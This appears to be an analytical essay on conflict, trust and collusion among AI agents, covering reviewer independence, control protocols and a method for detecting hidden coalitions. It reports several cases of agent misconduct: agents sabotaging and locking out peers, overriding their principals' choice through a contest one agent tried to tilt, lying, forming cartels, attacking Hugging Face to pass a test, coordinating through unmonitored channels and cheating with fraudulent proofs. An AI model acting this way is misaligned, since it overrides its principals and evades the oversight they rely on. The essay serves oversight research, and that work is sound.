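In many of the successful episodes, agents came to attribute the others' behaviour to conflicting instructions rather than hostility. They then apologised in files or notes attached to their code, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

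Anthropic suspects that considering the other agents' point of view was important, because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do so and escalated the most. That fits the theory, since correcting a mistaken belief about motives should raise each agent's estimate of the others' restraint. But the models also differ in ability and training, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. A better test would be to tell the agents about each other's instructions at the start. If Sonnet 4.6 then reached truces as often as Mythos 5, its earlier failures came from a lack of information, but if it kept fighting, they had another cause, such as an unwillingness to stop.

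The agents' apologies probably mattered less than the actions that accompanied them. An agent that restores access to others it had locked out gives up a contest it had already won, which an exploiter would be unlikely to do. Removing sabotage is weaker evidence of good faith when the agent could quickly put it back.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a contest. Each wrote a version of the program in its own language, and they compared the versions' performance. The Go and TypeScript agents then accepted defeat and left the program to the Rust agent. By Fearon's reasoning, a contest helps by replacing private claims with results that everyone can see. But it doesn't make the losers keep their word, and they could have resumed the fight. They didn't, which suggests some disposition to honour agreements, though that disposition may not last against an opponent that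 never honours its own.

Training could have produced or weakened this disposition. Anderson reports that when Anthropic introduced training to make Claude more resistant to adversarial agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Opus 4.8. Training agents to protect themselves may therefore also teach them to attack.

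### Peace at the principals' expense

The contest ended the conflict when the Go and TypeScript agents conceded, but that meant abandoning two of the three migrations the agents had been told to make. No principal had agreed to choose the language by performance. A principal might have wanted TypeScript because its staff already knew it, even if the program ran more slowly.

The agents had ended the sabotage, but the contest wasn't neutral. In its reasoning, the Rust agent looked for measures that the others would accept as fair but that would probably favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

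No outcome could have given all three principals what they had asked for, so the losers' concession isn't necessarily a failure. But the agents made a choice that belonged to their principals. Asking for a human returned that choice to people, who could change the instructions or explain why the language mattered, but it takes time and depends on somebody answering. As a middle course, the agents could stop the sabotage at once, restore the original program and leave the choice of language open until their principals decide.

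### From single agents to groups

The experiment made conflict likely because it gave three agents instructions that couldn't all be satisfied and enough control over a shared machine to shut each other out. Each agent acted alone, with no teammates or group labels, so the conflict can't have come from favouritism towards a group.

Peace could be harder to keep between groups than between individuals. If any one of ten members can break a truce, and each has a 93% chance of keeping it, the chance that all ten keep it is only 48%. By the rule of the assurance game, the other side should then lock the group out, even though it trusts each member individually. Several older models also judged a cheating outsider more harshly than a cheating insider. Agents with this bias might be quicker to mistake an outsider's precaution for an attack.

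But groups also have means of restraint that a single agent lacks. On the message board that OpenAI's agents built, a peer's objection stopped one agent from carrying out a plan. A group can make its promises more credible by requiring its members' consent before anyone acts against outsiders, or by publicly punishing a member who breaks a truce.

An experimenter could measure these effects by giving each of the three migrations to a team of five agents. In one version, any member could act against the other teams on its own, and in another, it would first need its teammates' approval. If teams that required approval reached truces sooner, then both the way a group makes decisions and the model its members run would matter.

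## Should trust be built across group lines, or is distrust a safeguard?

Agents that end a conflict can then work together, which is usually what their principals want. But a principal may also rely on one group of agents to catch the other's mistakes, and groups that get on well may be less willing to report each other.

### What agents lose by keeping to their own group

Groups that refuse to deal with each other lose trade. Suppose that each of 100 agents needs a partner with a particular skill, and that any other agent has a 5% chance of having it. An agent that can deal with all 99 others has a 99.4% chance of finding a partner. If the agents split into two groups of 50 and deal only within their own group, the chance is still 92%, but in ten groups of ten it is only 37%. Refusing to deal with other groups therefore prevents few trades when the population splits into two large groups,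 but most trades when it splits into many small ones.

Distrust does more harm when agents can't avoid each other, as the sabotage among the Claude agents with conflicting instructions showed. Anthropic finds that agents already work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they have trouble when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Agents from different groups will often meet as peers of this kind.

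A closed group also ignores correct information. GPT-4o, for example, benefited much less from a right answer when it came from a peer unlike itself. Yet outsiders may be more useful advisers. If a related agent shares 80% of an agent's mistakes and an outsider shares 40%, the outsider is three times as likely to be right when the agent is wrong.

### Why distrust can prevent collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could safely use very capable AI systems without trusting any of them, as long as the systems checked each other and couldn't collude. He had in mind question-answering systems, with some proposing answers and others looking for faults. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he extended the idea to large projects. Competing systems propose plans, people choose between them with advice from competing critics, specialised agents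 carry out the steps, and other systems monitor the work.

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can hardly see |
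| Everyone knows the situation | Participants lack shared knowledge of it |

The trust rule shows why collusion requires more trust in each member as a group grows. Suppose four reviewers can each gain 1 by hiding a fault together, but each will lose 9 if any of the others reports it. A reviewer that cares only about these payoffs needs to be 90% sure that the other three will all stay silent. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must be about 96.5% sure of each, or 98.8% in a group of ten. Distrust prevents collusion here because reviewers who are less sure of each other won't take the risk.

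Independence also lowers the chance that a fault gets through when some reviewers are dishonest. If each of four reviewers would hide a fault with probability 0.2, and they decide independently, all four hide it with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

If four reviewers each have a 20% chance of hiding a fault and decide independently, all four will hide it 0.16% of the time. If they act as one group, the probability is 20%, or 125 times as high. Distrust between groups does not prevent collusion within them, so extra reviewers help only if they add independent judgements. Twelve reviewers in three united groups that decide independently of each other would all hide the fault 0.8% of the time, five times as often as four independent reviewers.

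A single honest reviewer is enough only if somebody acts on its report. Almost a quarter of the DeepMind agents objected to the cheating, but nobody read their complaints during the run. However, rejecting all flagged work would also reject some sound work. If four reviewers each wrongly flag 5% of sound work, independently of one another, 18.5% of sound work will be flagged at least once. It would make more sense for a report to trigger a closer check than an automatic rejection.

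Separation can also conceal harm. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude break its attack into harmless-looking subtasks and give them to other Claude agents. Anderson concludes that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to the group they form. Even if agents work separately, somebody has to check what their combined work does.

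Anderson also expects rogue swarms to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because agents whose goals are too large to pursue alone have the most reason to recruit others. This would strengthen the case for separation, but the evidence is mixed. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to the modest goal of passing their test.

### How independent are the reviewers?

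Reviewers can fail together without colluding, because they may all miss the same fault. Suppose each misses a fault 20% of the time. With probability c, all four give the same verdict, and otherwise they judge independently. The chance that all of them miss the fault is then

0.2c + 0.0016(1 − c).

At c = 0.1, this is 2.1%, about 13 times the figure for independent reviewers. Using ten reviewers instead of four lowers it only to 2.0%, because the first term doesn't depend on the number of reviewers. Distrust doesn't help either, since reviewers who distrust each other can still have the same blind spot.

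Language models seem to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share a developer or architecture or are similar in size. But models from different companies can err just as similarly. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies have disclosed no direct relationship. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so they may be less independent as reviewers.

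*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, which the paper suggests could come from overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures. In the formula above, c is also the correlation between any two reviewers' verdicts. If c were 0.78, the midpoint of that range, all four reviewers would miss the fault 15.6% of the time, so the last three would add little protection.

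However, that comparison probably exaggerates the problem. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so when something surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Neither study tested how often models miss or hide faults in each other's work. A principal can measure that directly by planting faults and counting how many get past every reviewer.

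The principal can also preserve whatever independence the agents have. Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to defer to an apparent consensus when they deliberate or vote, so each reviewer should submit its verdict before seeing the others'. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch, a practice that is still unusual. When one copy of a model goes wrong, other copies in the same situation are likely to go wrong too.

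Different model families may be hard to find. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* objects that Drexler pictured many separate AI services, whereas the field ended up with a few large laboratories and their models. If there were only three families, and all copies within a family behaved alike, adding reviewers could not bring the 20% below 0.8%. Giving copies opposing roles might help, since Claude agents with conflicting instructions didn't side with each other, but the copies would still share blind spots.

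Critics also doubt that opposed roles would restrain systems far more capable than people. Such systems might see that they would all gain by cooperating and find a way their designers hadn't foreseen, perhaps by predicting each other's choices as the proof-searching programs do. Drexler replies that designers can create conditions in which collusion fails, though he doesn't claim that every collection of systems will be safe. Experiments on current models can't settle this disagreement.

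### Building trust without losing the safeguard

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different jobs. Agents that do the work gain from trusting outsiders, while agents that review it need to be independent of the agents they review. A principal can therefore trade with other groups and still keep its reviewers separate from the agents they check.

How it can do so depends on who has authority over the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings:

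| Setting | Basis of trust | Source of new risks | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | Provenance, or where the agent comes from | Unplanned group behaviour and errors that spread | The organisation |
| Several organisations share rules | Mediation through the shared framework | Diverging incentives and partners that are hard to inspect | Each organisation and the shared framework |
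| Open environment | Verification, without which there is no trust | Partners nobody can verify and the behaviour of whole populations | Each organisation, and many acting together |

An organisation may wrongly assume that it controls every agent involved. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer messages, for example, the organisation is now dealing with an agent it doesn't control. Credentials can establish where that agent comes from, but the organisation still needs a way to handle mistakes and misconduct.

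**Shared records** keep one misjudged act from splitting agents into camps, but they can show a cartel which member cut its price. It may be best to let agents see whether a partner delivered what it promised, and let only the agents' principals see the partner's prices and its judgments of other agents' work.

**Common rules** can remove some of the need for trust. Reid and colleagues describe an assistant that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney without saying where the traveller is leaving from. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with an empty departure airport field, the booking agent would have asked. A form also leaves less room than free text for agents to arrange a price or exchange favours, so it can help both cooperation and separation.

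**Graduated sanctions** start small and increase with repeated offences. The Next Web reports that DeepMind's researchers took this idea from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people govern shared resources. Suppose a monitor mistakes honest conduct for cheating 5% of the time. If one apparent offence means permanent exclusion, only 36% of honest agents will remain after 20 dealings. If exclusion follows the third apparent offence, 92% will remain. The first two offences still need a penalty, or every agent could cheat twice without punishment.

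DeepMind's researchers also want agents to have a say in making the rules. As Clark notes, the agents in their experiment couldn't enforce any rules. The experiment therefore shows how a population can fail without enforcement powers, but not whether having them would help. Cheats could use the same powers to remove honest proofs, so it matters who decides disputes.

DeepMind researchers propose **monitored channels** as an alternative to cutting agents off from each other. According to The Indian Express, they argue that agents without a legitimate channel will build one that nobody monitors. Recent incidents support this. Anderson reports that OpenAI once cleared its agents' message board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in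 other test runs.

An official channel won't stop agents that want to hide something from building a secret one. But it removes the innocent reason for building one, which makes any secret channel more suspicious. An official channel can also spread misconduct, as DeepMind's library did with the fraudulent proofs, so someone has to read it while there is still time to act. For reviewers, DeepMind's argument conflicts with Drexler's, because an official channel gives them an easy way to agree on a verdict. A compromise would be to let reviewers report to their principal but not to each other until they have submitted their verdicts.

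**Memberships that cut across groups** can carry trust from one group to another. If trust passes along chains of ratings, two groups with no link between them give each other a score of zero. If an agent belongs to both groups, and one group rates it 0.9 and it rates a member of the other 0.9, the first group's trust in that member is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That chain depends on one agent, so several shared members are safer. The main experiments on favouritism in language models put each agent in only one group at a time, so they can't show whether overlapping memberships would reduce it.

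### How to find a hidden split

A principal has to know about a split before it can manage it. Counting each type of action can miss favouritism, so an observer has to compare how agents treat particular partners. To test reviewers, for example, the observer could submit the same faulty work under the names of insiders and outsiders. If the reviewers checked 100 pieces of work under each group's names and reported 80% of the faults from outsiders but 50% of those from insiders, the gap would be far too large to put down to chance.

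This method requires knowing which groups to compare. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, try to find the groups by looking inside the agents. They record the internal activity of each agent's neural network many times. For each pair of agents, they then estimate the mutual information, which measures how much an observer can learn about one agent's activity from the other's. Finally, they look for a division of the agents into two sides, S and T, that makes this sum small:

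cut(S, T) / vol(S) + cut(S, T) / vol(T).

The cut is the total mutual information between agents on opposite sides. The volume of a side is the sum of its members' links to all other agents, so links inside the side count twice. Dividing the cut by volume makes the method less likely to separate one weakly connected agent from the rest.

Suppose agents A and B share 0.8 units of information, C and D also share 0.8, and every other pair shares 0.1. Separating A and B from C and D gives a cut of 0.4 and a volume of 2 on each side, so the sum is 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. Separating A from everyone else gives 1.33, and grouping A with C and B with D gives 1.8. The method selects the first division because its sum is the lowest. Repeating the method within each side can reveal smaller groups.

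Berg and colleagues first tested the method on 12 very small agents in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. The agents earned rewards for choosing the same action as their group and their partner. In four of five runs, the method's first division kept every group intact, and in the fifth it misplaced one agent. The method found all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups during training, their rewards soon recovered, but the method still detected the new groups in all five runs.

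The researchers also checked for false alarms by training agents separately, each to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule acted alike 98% of the time, although they had never interacted. Two standard methods that compare behaviour wrongly detected three coalitions, while the new method found no meaningful boundary.

This check is less convincing than it looks. Berg and colleagues gave each separately trained agent different inputs while measuring them. In the main test, agents in a group received the same target as part of their input, and none could see another agent's actions, so the method may have detected the shared inputs. When the researchers gave the separately trained agents shared inputs, the false groups appeared. Real agents that merely read the same documents could cause the same false alarm.

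The test on a language model used a single small model, Qwen3-0.6B, rather than separate agents. The model processed sentences about four people, and the method compared the model's internal activity at their names. The method recovered the teams in all five runs when the text named them, and also when the text only described who worked with whom.

But the method missed working relationships when they conflicted with the labels. If the text put Alice and Bob on one team but described Alice working closely with Carol, the method grouped them by team name in every run. Observers would most need help finding trust clusters that cut across labels, and removing the labels may be necessary to reveal them.

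The method also needs access to each agent's internal activity, which a company is unlikely to have for another company's agents. And shared information doesn't necessarily indicate trust, since two rivals that watch each other closely could share a lot of it. Berg and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible coalitions for a closer look, and don't claim it can detect collusion or intent on its own.

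### Can agents cooperate and still report each other?

Ideally, an agent would work readily with a partner on permitted tasks and still report that partner for wrongdoing. The DeepMind whistleblowers came close to this, objecting when others cheated even though they had been told to collaborate. In the experiments on how cheating spreads, Claude Opus 5.5 also reported a faulty test every time, even though it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted into the record.

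In contrast, no agent on OpenAI's message board is known to have alerted a human. This may be partly because the DeepMind agents had a complaints tool that they believed reached the organisers, while some of OpenAI's agents saw no way to report. The two populations also ran different models, and the agents that found OpenAI's board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Loyalty to other AI systems could also discourage reporting. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) warns that agents may assess a peer inaccurately if a bad review could get it shut down.

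None of this shows whether agents will report a partner they have come to rely on. The accounts of the DeepMind experiment don't show whether the whistleblowers had relied on the agents they reported.

Training could make agents more selective. The reviewers that learned to demand a complete log before accepting a partner's work stayed accurate at the task itself. But Anderson warns that training agents to cooperate may make them defer to a group, while training them to compete may lead to conflict. Adding an AI grader to catch bad behaviour won't be enough if that behaviour still earns high rewards, because agents may learn to hide it or to collude with the grader.

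Reporting a partner is also easier when the agent has other partners to turn to. Suppose an agent earns 3 a round with a partner, has a discount factor of 0.9, and will lose that partner by reporting it. Future rounds with that partner are worth 27. If the agent earns nothing for one round and then finds an equally good partner, its future is worth 24.3, so it loses 2.7 by reporting. If nobody else will deal with it and it earns only 1 a round, its future is worth 9, so it loses 18. An agent that only its own group trusts therefore has the most to lose by reporting a member of that group.
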